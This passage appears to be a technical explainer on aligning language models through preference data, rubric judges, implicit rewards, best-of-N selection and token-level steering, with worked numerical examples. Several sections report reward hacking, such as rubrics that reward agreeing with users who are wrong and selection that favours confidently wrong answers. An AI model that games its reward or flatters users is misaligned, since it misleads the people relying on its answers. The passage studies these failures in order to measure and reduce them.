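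Preference data may also reward the wrong thing. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much people favoured agreeable answers in three public preference datasets, subtracting the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

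Much of this is harmless, because people often favoured agreement where the user was right. But for invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment therefore looks safer for a team worried about flattery, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets to compare the results.

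### Written principles and a judge model

A team can also write down what it wants, have a language model grade outputs against that document, and use the grades as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of guiding training with a fixed set of principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's published constitution into 329 grading items, each with a definition, a scale and the passage it came from. Users can weight the items separately.

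A document can also supply preference pairs. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, started with IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines. A larger model wrote questions about each passage and, for each question, one answer that followed the passage's values and one that contradicted them. This produced about 164,000 pairs without human preference labels.

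The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate synthetic example answers, then trained it on the pairs. Against the other methods tested, a judge model rated its answers better 60% of the time after imitation and 62% after the second step. With the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the document, the figures were 65% and 64%. Most of the benefit evidently came from the example answers, so another team might try those first.

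The wording of a grading rubric can introduce a fault that its author never intended. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 attractive-sounding values, without mentioning flattery. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained one small Llama model on the rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge.

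That is a small effect, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. But the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so a longer run might have made it worse.

Rubrics can also penalize honesty about uncertainty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests automatically written rubrics on questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one example, an answer that falsely gave a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest one. Testing a new rubric on confident false answers before training on it is worthwhile.

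### Rules that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The tilt then multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If the original model passes 5% of the time and β is 0.25, the target passes 74% of the time.

Clear rules also help when a model does the judging. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) found that its judge was more accurate on pairs decided by hard rules than on pairs decided by broader principles.

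Fixed checks are limited mainly by their scope. A program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and no simple rule can measure tact. Training against a fixed check can also lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while true quality falls.

### The model's own judgments

With no labels, judge or rule, a team can reward the model for agreeing with itself. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes two common approaches. One samples many answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common answer. The other rewards answers in which the model is confident.

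These methods add no outside information about which answers are correct. They can make a usually correct model more consistent, but they also reinforce its confident mistakes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five such rewards on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and concluded that they eventually collapse whatever the training settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Averaging over the tokens instead encouraged repetitive padding. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

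*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how the damage spreads. A change that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as towards one particular number, earns reward on all the problems, whereas a change specific to one problem earns reward only on that problem. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem while its self-assessed reward continues to rise. Checking a few answers externally would help a team stop training before that happens.

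### An aligned model and its unaligned version

Someone may have an aligned model and the version from before its alignment, but no record of the reward or preferences used. The derivation of the tilted distribution shows how to recover a usable reward from the two models:

r(x) = β · log( p*(x) / p(x) ) + β · log Z

The last term depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. It changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the tilted distribution, so it can be left out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Treating the aligned model as p* and the unaligned one as p gives the implicit reward:

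r̂(x) = β · log( p_aligned(x) / p_unaligned(x) )

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the log ratios are about −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. The original rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the formula recovers the differences between them exactly.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that the formula applies to any fine-tuned model, even one trained without a reward. One can treat the model as the best solution for some reward and calculate what that reward would be. They took the difference between a small Llama 2 chat model and its base version and used it to steer a much larger base model.

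The implicit reward captures every difference between the two models, including accidental ones. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma chat model into a Llama one, using the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored highest. A formatting symbol scored lowest, just below "Love", so a stylistic habit lowered the score more than a difference in values did.

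Another problem is that very unlikely tokens can have large log ratios. If one model assigns a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other assigns it one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, far larger than any in the three-answer example, although neither model would realistically produce the token. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models.

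Implicit rewards also depend heavily on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models on the same preferences. The implicit ones were generally less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Increasing the probability of one phrasing may leave the probability of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even reduce it. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which is less sensitive to wording.

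On a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network and returning to the start, implicit reward models picked the correct route 99.3% of the time but never produced one themselves. The weakness therefore does not come from a rule that a model must be able to write a good answer before it can recognise one.

If there is no unaligned version, a similar comparison is possible with one model. *REAR* (2026) compares the model's probabilities for an answer with and without a stated preference in the prompt, and uses the difference to score how well the answer satisfies that preference. This presumably works only for preferences that the model already responds to when asked.

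### Which rewards can be learned

Preference sets and judges provide examples, but a team still has to learn from them what makes an answer good. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) studies when this is possible for test-time alignment. The theory assumes that every answer is either good or bad, and that the true rule for telling them apart belongs to a known class. It also assumes that, for almost every prompt, the original model gives a good answer with probability at least γ. The learner sees m training prompts, each with k sampled answers marked good or bad. For a new prompt, it must pick a good answer from k fresh samples.

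Whether this is possible depends on a quantity called the alignment dimension. Take d pairs of answers, each pair with its prompt. There are 2^d ways to choose a winner in every pair. If, for each of these ways, the class contains a rule that makes all the winners good and all the losers bad, then the results for some pairs give no information about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

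The main theorem is that a class can be learned if and only if this dimension is finite. Sampling about (1/γ) · log(2/ε) answers is enough to keep the error rate below ε. If the original model gives a good answer 10% of the time (γ = 0.1) and the acceptable error rate is 5% (ε = 0.05), that means 37 samples. The number of labelled prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε, where δ is the allowed chance that training fails.

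The method that achieves this learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates. Suppose there are B bad answers and the learner correctly judges every pair containing one good and one bad answer. Each good answer then wins at least B times, while a bad one can beat only the other B − 1 bad answers, so the answer with the most wins must be good.

If the dimension is infinite, no method works for every rule in the class, however much data it has. Two common strategies can also fail on classes that are learnable. The first learns a good-or-bad rule from the training data and then applies it to new candidates. Suppose each prompt has numbered answers that are good up to a cutoff, which varies unpredictably between prompts, and the original model produces only the last good answer and the first bad one. The cutoff for a new prompt can't be learned in advance, but a learner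 given both candidates can choose the lower number. A graded score that falls as the number rises would also solve this example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether such scores are enough in general.

The second strategy is pessimism, which accepts an answer only if it is good under every rule consistent with the data. This strategy solves the numbered example. But on a new prompt with two candidates, the first may be bad under some of the remaining rules and the second bad under others, so the learner accepts neither.

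These results favour comparing candidates side by side, but they do not yet cover the usual public preference datasets. Those typically record only which of two answers someone preferred, so both may be good or both bad. Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from such comparisons as an open problem.

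## Choosing among finished outputs

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest form of test-time alignment, generates several outputs, scores each with a reward and returns the best. It requires only repeated queries to the model, without access to its weights or output probabilities. It works for images as well as text if the reward can score a finished image.

### Best-of-N sampling

1. Send the same prompt N times, with random sampling, to get N independent outputs.
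2. Score each output with the reward.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

The three answers from the previous section, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With N = 4, best-of-N returns A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.24. It returns C if any sample is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴, or 0.19. The remaining probability, 0.57, is for B.

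| N | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from original | Upper limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.84 |
| 64 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 3.17 |

The limit in the last column is log N − (N − 1)/N. To derive it, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original model's outputs that score lower. The rank of a single random output is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its rank has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

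∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log( N·u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This limit is exact when every output is very unlikely and no two outputs tie. Otherwise the true divergence is lower, as in the table. The limit grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 at N = 1,000.

Best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution but doesn't match it exactly. At an average reward of 0.95, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.40, while best-of-4 has one of 0.46. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the two become close as outputs get longer.

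### Coverage

Best-of-N cannot return an output that the original model never produces, and it needs many samples to find a rare one. A 95% chance of seeing C at least once takes 59 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient. For a distribution q that someone would like to match, it is

K(q) = E_q[ q(x) / p(x) ]

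A high coefficient means poor coverage. It is 1 if q is the original model, 6 if q splits evenly between B and C, and 1/0.05 = 20 if q always returns C. On tasks with right and wrong answers, a natural choice of q is the original model restricted to its correct answers. The coefficient is then 1 divided by the model's success rate.

The coefficient limits what any selection method can guarantee. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's outputs, and let regret be the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of q's. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method there is a case with coverage coefficient at most K and error at most ε² in which

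regret ≥ ¼ · √( K · ε² )

The result applies for K from 16 to the model's largest possible coefficient, which is 20 in the example. With K = 20 and ε² = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is 0.11 on a scale where C is worth 2.

A variation on the three answers shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a reward model scores A and B correctly and gives both B and C a score of 1. C makes up 5% of outputs, so an error of size δ on C adds 0.05·δ² to the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is 0.01, δ can be as large as 0.45, and C's true value may be 1.45 or 0.55. The outputs, their probabilities and their scores are identical in the two cases, so any method must return C equally often in both. A method that returns B half the time and C half the time loses about 0.22 in each case, compared with always returning the better of the two. Returning C more often reduces the loss in one case and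 increases it equally in the other. Extra samples do not help, because they carry the same scores. Only a more accurate reward or a model that produces good answers more often reduces the loss.

### Why a larger N eventually hurts

We can add a fourth answer, D, a confident and well-formatted mistake that the original model gives once in a thousand times, with A's probability reduced by the same amount. The reward model scores D at 3, but its true reward is 0. With N = 4, D almost never appears. With N = 64, best-of-N returns D 6% of the time, and the average true reward is near its peak of 1.84. With N = 1,000, it returns D 63% of the time. The average score rises from 2.03 at N = 64 to 2.63 at N = 1,000, while the average true reward falls to 0.74.

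Best-of-N sampling can lead to reward hacking at test time. It can make an output up to N times as likely as it was under the original model, and the outputs that gain most are rare ones with very high scores. The reward model was trained on few such outputs, so its errors on them can be large even if it is accurate on typical ones.

The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-N includes both effects. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most

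K/N + √( N · ε² )

The first term falls as N grows, because a good output is more likely to be among the samples. The second rises, because selection increasingly favors outputs that the reward model overrates. Even at the best N, this limit shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting ε to an eighth would cut the limit only to a quarter. The paper also constructs cases in which best-of-N does no better than this limit.

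Accuracy also rises and then falls as N grows on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-N to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, found the same pattern with three models on the 1,319 test problems. The average score of the selected answer kept rising after accuracy began to fall. Huang and colleagues found that four of their models were less accurate with N = 8,192 than with a single sample.

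All three teams got these results with a small OpenAssistant reward model. With better reward models, Huang and colleagues sometimes saw accuracy rise throughout the range they tested. Accuracy can also fall much further on unfamiliar tasks. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues saw it drop from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

### InferenceTimePessimism

One remedy is to limit how much more likely any output can become. The tilted distribution multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its reward. InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, uses a multiplier that rises in a straight line:

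q(x) = p(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − λ)/β )

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β means more caution. This q is the best distribution when the penalty for change is the chi-squared divergence, ½ · E_p[ (q(x)/p(x) − 1)² ], instead of the KL divergence. The square heavily penalizes raising a rare output's probability by a large factor. With β = 0.25, the three answers get probabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, whereas the tilted distribution with the same β gives C a probability of 0.91.

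1. Generate N outputs and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the multipliers of these outputs average 1.
3. Go through the outputs in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest multiplier possible.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one further sample if none passes.

Only β controls how cautious the method is, so drawing more samples cannot lower its performance below a guaranteed level. With the best β, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the best β depends on K and ε, which a team seldom knows.

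The team compared the method with best-of-N at N = 8,192 on GSM8K. The table shows the relative change in accuracy for three of the models, compared with drawing a single sample. It includes results with the small OpenAssistant reward model and with ArmoRM, which is larger and better.

| Model | Best-of-N, OpenAssistant | Pessimism, OpenAssistant | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimism, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
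| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, since the team picked the best β for each case but kept N fixed. They report that best-of-N does about as well when N is well chosen. They expected this for tasks with right and wrong answers, where their theory gives best-of-N a much better guarantee. So the experiments support using pessimism to protect against too large an N, but do not show that it performs better than best-of-N when both are well tuned. Improving the reward model made far more difference than changing the selection method.

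### Newer selection rules

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question the goal of maximising average true reward. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so their scores may mean little beyond the ranking they give. The paper instead studies the win rate, which is how often the selected output beats a random one from the original model. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the best possible selection method up to a logarithmic factor, while InferenceTimePessimism can be far worse.

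They also give a simple way to stop performance from falling as N grows, which is to generate N outputs and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is a chosen number. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, the method picks at random from the best 20. However large N is, this makes no output more than about M times as likely as it was under the original model. In the three-answer example, with M = 4, the method returns B 80% of the time and C 20%. The results are purely theoretical, and M still has to suit the reward model's accuracy.

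Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for unfamiliar outputs. They train a small network on the original model's answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so they use its error as the penalty. Training the network requires prompts but no labels, which suits a team without the original alignment data.

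| Accuracy on | Reward model only, peak and N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, peak and N = 512 | Penalty only, peak and N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K prompts, yet on BigBench-Hard the penalty alone did better than any combination with the reward. This result reflects the weakness of the reward model as much as the strength of the penalty. Choosing the most typical answer works when typical answers tend to be correct, but would presumably do badly where the best answers are unusual.

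The right amount of caution may also vary between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use the scores on each prompt to estimate how the outputs are distributed near the top of the scale, and shift between best-of-N and pessimism accordingly. They report better results than either fixed rule on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* instead combines several reward models, and finds that calibrating their weights reduced reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images.

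### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, separate the problem of approximating the tilted distribution from that of deciding how strong the tilt should be. For the first they propose Best-of-Poisson:

1. Draw a random whole number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Generate n′ + 1 outputs.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

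μ can be any positive number, so the strength varies smoothly rather than in whole steps. In the three-answer example, μ = 3 gives an average of four samples and returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.28, 0.53 and 0.18. If the scores are evenly spread, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 above that of the tilted distribution with the same average score.

Best-of-Poisson does not prevent reward hacking, because the tilted distribution depends on the same imperfect reward. In the team's experiments, true reward rose and then fell under both Best-of-Poisson and best-of-N. HedgeTune addresses this by finding the point at which to stop. It needs true rewards for a calibration set, perhaps from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It replaces each output's score with its rank u and finds where the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-N, that is the N that solves

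∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where r*(u) is the average true reward of outputs with rank u. Similar equations give the best μ for Best-of-Poisson and the best β for soft best-of-N, which picks randomly among the N outputs with weights exp(r(x)/β).

Soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, and *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) gives a formula for how quickly. For the three answers, the formula guarantees a KL divergence below 0.05 with 15 samples when β = 1, but only with about 300 when β = 0.25, because the smaller β tilts the distribution more strongly towards rare outputs.

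In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of a single text and made the reward wrong only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a tuned β earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on noisy preferences and used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Where true reward had a peak, tuning found it. Where the small model's scores consistently disagreed with the true reward, the best choice was to sample from the original model without selecting among its outputs.

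True reward can have more than one turning point as N grows, although the paper states that it can have at most one and that solving the equation is therefore enough. Suppose that only answers in the top 0.01% of scores, or between the top 1% and the top 10%, are good. The chance of returning a good answer is then 9% at N = 1, 70% at N = 30, 10% at N = 1,000 and almost 100% at N = 100,000. Such a reward would be odd, but plotting the whole curve from the calibration data would reveal it and requires nothing extra.

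### QAlign

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, draw samples from the tilted distribution without ever taking the maximum. Their method, QAlign, uses a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output depends only on the one before:

1. Generate a complete answer.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that point, and have the model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer, and replace the old one with probability min( 1, exp( (r_new − r_old)/β ) · L_old/L_new ), where L is the length of an answer.
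4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, recording the current answer each time.

If both answers have the same length, the chain always accepts a higher-scoring one. With β = 1, it accepts an answer that scores one point lower 37% of the time. Accepting some lower-scoring answers keeps the chain from simply climbing to the highest score. Over many steps, the share of time it spends on each answer approaches that answer's probability in the tilted distribution.

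The acceptance rule normally requires the original model's probabilities for both answers. These probabilities cancel here because the original model generates the new ending, leaving only the length ratio that comes from choosing the position at random. QAlign therefore works without access to probabilities, but it needs an interface that can continue a partial answer, which some commercial services lack. Successive answers also share their opening text, so the chain can be slow to reach a very different answer.

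QAlign's final answer is the most common result in the chain or, for open-ended text, the answer that overlaps most with the others. Running more steps makes the approximation more accurate without strengthening the tilt, whereas increasing N in best-of-N does strengthen it.

Faria and Smith compared QAlign with preference tuning using Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. One version had learned only from example answers, and a second had also undergone direct preference optimization (DPO) on 271,000 preference pairs. QAlign used the first version and a reward model trained on the second version's preference data. Both methods had the same test-time budget of 1,024 answers per question, which the preference-tuned model used for majority voting.

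| Accuracy | QAlign | DPO model with majority vote | Majority vote, no reward | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.0% | 55.8% | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 87.9% | 86.3% | 74.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.5% | 45.4% | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| MMLU-Redux | 62.5% | 62.7% | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| IFEval | 75.4% | 76.2% | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| Average | 67.1% | 65.6% | 62.3% | 53.5% |

QAlign's lead over the preference-tuned model comes from two tests, mostly TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The tuned model was slightly ahead on the other three. Matching preference tuning overall through sampling alone is still impressive, though few services could afford to generate a thousand answers per question. Majority voting without any reward also beat best-of-N by almost nine points, so much of QAlign's advantage over best-of-N may come from combining many answers instead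 of picking the one with the highest score.

### Choosing N

To detect reward hacking, a team has to compare the scores with a measure it trusts, such as correct answers or human ratings on a sample of prompts, because the scores rise whether or not quality does. Scores that keep rising with N while the trusted measure levels off or falls are a warning sign. Reading the winning outputs can also help, because reward models often favour certain formatting and other surface features, which become more common among the winners.

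N is easy to choose when trusted rewards are available for a large pool of outputs. A developer can generate a few hundred outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, use that pool to calculate the average true reward for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and choose the N where the average peaks or a slightly smaller one. The peak depends on the model, reward and kind of prompt, so it needs rechecking when any of them changes.

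Rating every output is expensive, and a company may have only a log of past use, with one answer and one customer rating per prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to use such a log to choose N, the number of answers that best-of-N generates before keeping the highest-scoring one. They generate extra answers to each prompt and find the fraction u that the logged answer outscores. They then weight its rating by N·u^(N−1), the factor by which best-of-N would change that answer's probability. For N = 4, an answer that outscores 90% of the others gets a weight of 2.9, and one that outscores half gets 0.5. They also use a model's predictions of the ratings to reduce noise, and use the weighted ratings to correct errors in those predictions.

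Estimates for a large N are still imprecise, because they depend on the few logged answers that happen to rank near the top. The team therefore calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement for each N, picks the N where this estimate is highest, and uses N = 1 if no estimate is above zero. Compared with picking the N with the highest estimated reward, this rule less often made answers worse than a single sample on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B and the OpenAssistant reward model. Always using N = 256 often made answers worse.

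A team with no trusted ratings cannot locate the peak, so the safer choices are a small N, such as 4 or 8, or majority voting where answers are short enough to match.

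## Steering a language model as it writes

Best-of-N discards most of the text it generates, and it cannot correct an answer that goes wrong in the first sentence. Steering during generation acts on each token or short stretch of text before the model writes the rest. A developer can steer through the prompt, the next-token probabilities, or the model's internal activations, listed from least to most access required.

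### Prompts

A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) corrected this with a fixed prompt called URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three worked examples: a question about renewable energy, a role-play about a detective questioning a suspect, and a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers are friendly and well organised, and the last one explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, but because it never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result.

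The team tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary requests and ChatGPT graded the safety of the rest, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Average score | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain worked examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Base model, examples retrieved for each request | 3.72 | 2.17 |
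| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Official chat version | 4.47 | 5.00 |

With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions (4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B, and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama 2 70B). The graders may have favoured URIAL because the team modelled the style of its examples on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Open models, including those using URIAL, remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues note that these tasks and interactive agents may still need tuning.

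URIAL grew out of a study of how much alignment tuning changes a model. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token the chat version had chosen. The base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the differences shrank as the answer went on. They concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

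The measurement makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicted each token from the chat version's preceding words. If 7% of tokens differ, a 200-token answer has 14 that differ, any of which could turn a refusal into compliance. The two models have safety scores of 1.57 and 5.00 even though they choose the same token most of the time.

Later tests support the idea of shallow alignment more for safety than for helpfulness. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the points in an answer where steering helps most. These points clustered near the start for harmful requests but were spread throughout the answer for ordinary ones. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests and poorly on ordinary ones. A good opening may therefore be enough for many refusals but not for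 a helpful answer.

### Why an unfinished answer needs a forecast

Reward models usually grade finished answers, whereas token-level steering has to act before the answer is complete. The tilted distribution shows what the missing grade should be. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and v a candidate for the next token. The tilted distribution chooses v with probability

p*(v | s) = p(v | s) · E_p[ exp(r(x)/β) | s, v ] / Z(s)

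Here Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and E_p averages over every way the original model could finish the answer after v. We get the formula by adding up the tilted probabilities of all answers that begin with s followed by v. A token therefore gains probability if it tends to lead to good answers, whether or not the text looks good so far.

Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it is not. The original model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time, "No" 30% and "That" 10%. A correct finished answer has a reward of 2 and an incorrect one 0. After "Yes", the model reaches a correct answer 10% of the time, perhaps by adding that this is a myth. It reaches one 90% of the time after "No" and 60% after "That".

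With β = 1, the multiplier for "Yes" is 0.9 · e⁰ + 0.1 · e² = 1.64. The multipliers for "No" and "That" are 6.75 and 4.83. Multiplying the original probabilities by these numbers and rescaling gives 0.28 for "Yes", 0.58 for "No" and 0.14 for "That".

Computing these averages directly would mean writing many complete continuations for every candidate token at every step. Practical methods use a cheaper signal instead.

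### Four ways to adjust the next token

**ARGS**, or reward-guided search, applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use this procedure:

1. Take the k tokens that the language model considers most likely, with k = 10 in most of their tests.
2. Append each one to the text so far and score the result with the reward model.
3. Give each token the score log p(v | s) + w · r(s, v), where w sets the strength of the steering and plays the part of 1/β.
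4. Add the token with the highest score to the text, or sample a token in proportion to the exponential of its score, and repeat.

Step 2 is the weak point because the reward model was trained on complete answers. It might score a bare "Yes" at 1.0, "That" at 0.5 and "No" at 0.2 just because "Yes" sounds agreeable. With w = 1, steering would then raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.75.

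**Controlled decoding** trains a separate network to make the forecast. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the network, called a prefix scorer, learns to predict the final reward from any unfinished answer:

1. Have the original model write complete answers to a set of training prompts, and score them with the reward model.
2. Cut each answer off at every token, and train the network to minimise the squared error between its prediction V(s) and the expected final reward.
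3. During generation, score each candidate token as log p(v | s) + V(s, v)/β, then choose or sample as in ARGS.

The expected reward in step 2 is unknown. One method uses the reward the finished answer received as the target at every position. Another uses the network's average prediction one token later as the target, and the real reward only at the end. The second method requires the original model's token probabilities during training, but neither requires the original data.

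A perfect prefix scorer would predict 0.2 for "Yes", 1.8 for "No" and 1.2 for "That". The resulting probabilities are close to the exact ones but not identical, because the method averages the reward, while the exact formula averages the exponential of the reward.

**GenARM** uses a reward model that scores individual tokens. As *PARM* (2025) describes it, *GenARM* (2024) trains a second language model on labelled pairs of answers and defines the reward of an answer as the sum of its log probabilities under that model:

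r(x) = Σ log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

During generation, each candidate token v gets the score log p(v | s) + log π(v | s)/β, where π is the reward model's distribution. One pass through the reward model scores the entire vocabulary, whereas ARGS must score each candidate separately. *UniARM* (2026) describes how a user can combine several such models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, by adding their log probabilities with chosen weights. *PARM* replaces the separate models with a single model that takes the weights as input.

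**Proxy tuning** borrows the difference between a small aligned model and its unaligned version. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

new logit = large model's logit + small aligned model's logit − small unaligned model's logit

This multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the implicit reward from the section on setting the target, calculated token by token with β = 1. The combination did better than the small aligned model alone on all the paper's tests except ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, where it was 0.1% behind.

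The method requires the large model's next-token scores but not its weights, and all three models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement by having the models predict bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It steered Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo 2 1B, and the steered model consistently did better than either the Llama base model or the small tuned model. Running two 1-billion-parameter models alongside an 8-billion-parameter model adds roughly a quarter to the computation.

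The table applies each method to the question about the Great Wall, with β = 1. The signals are invented for every method except the exact tilt and controlled decoding.

| Method | Signal for "Yes", "No", "That" | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Exact tilt | Multipliers of 1.64, 6.75, 4.83 | 0.28, 0.58, 0.14 |
| ARGS | Rewards for unfinished text of 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 |
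| Controlled decoding | Forecast rewards of 0.2, 1.8, 1.2 | 0.25, 0.63, 0.12 |
| GenARM | Reward model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.38, 0.56, 0.06 |
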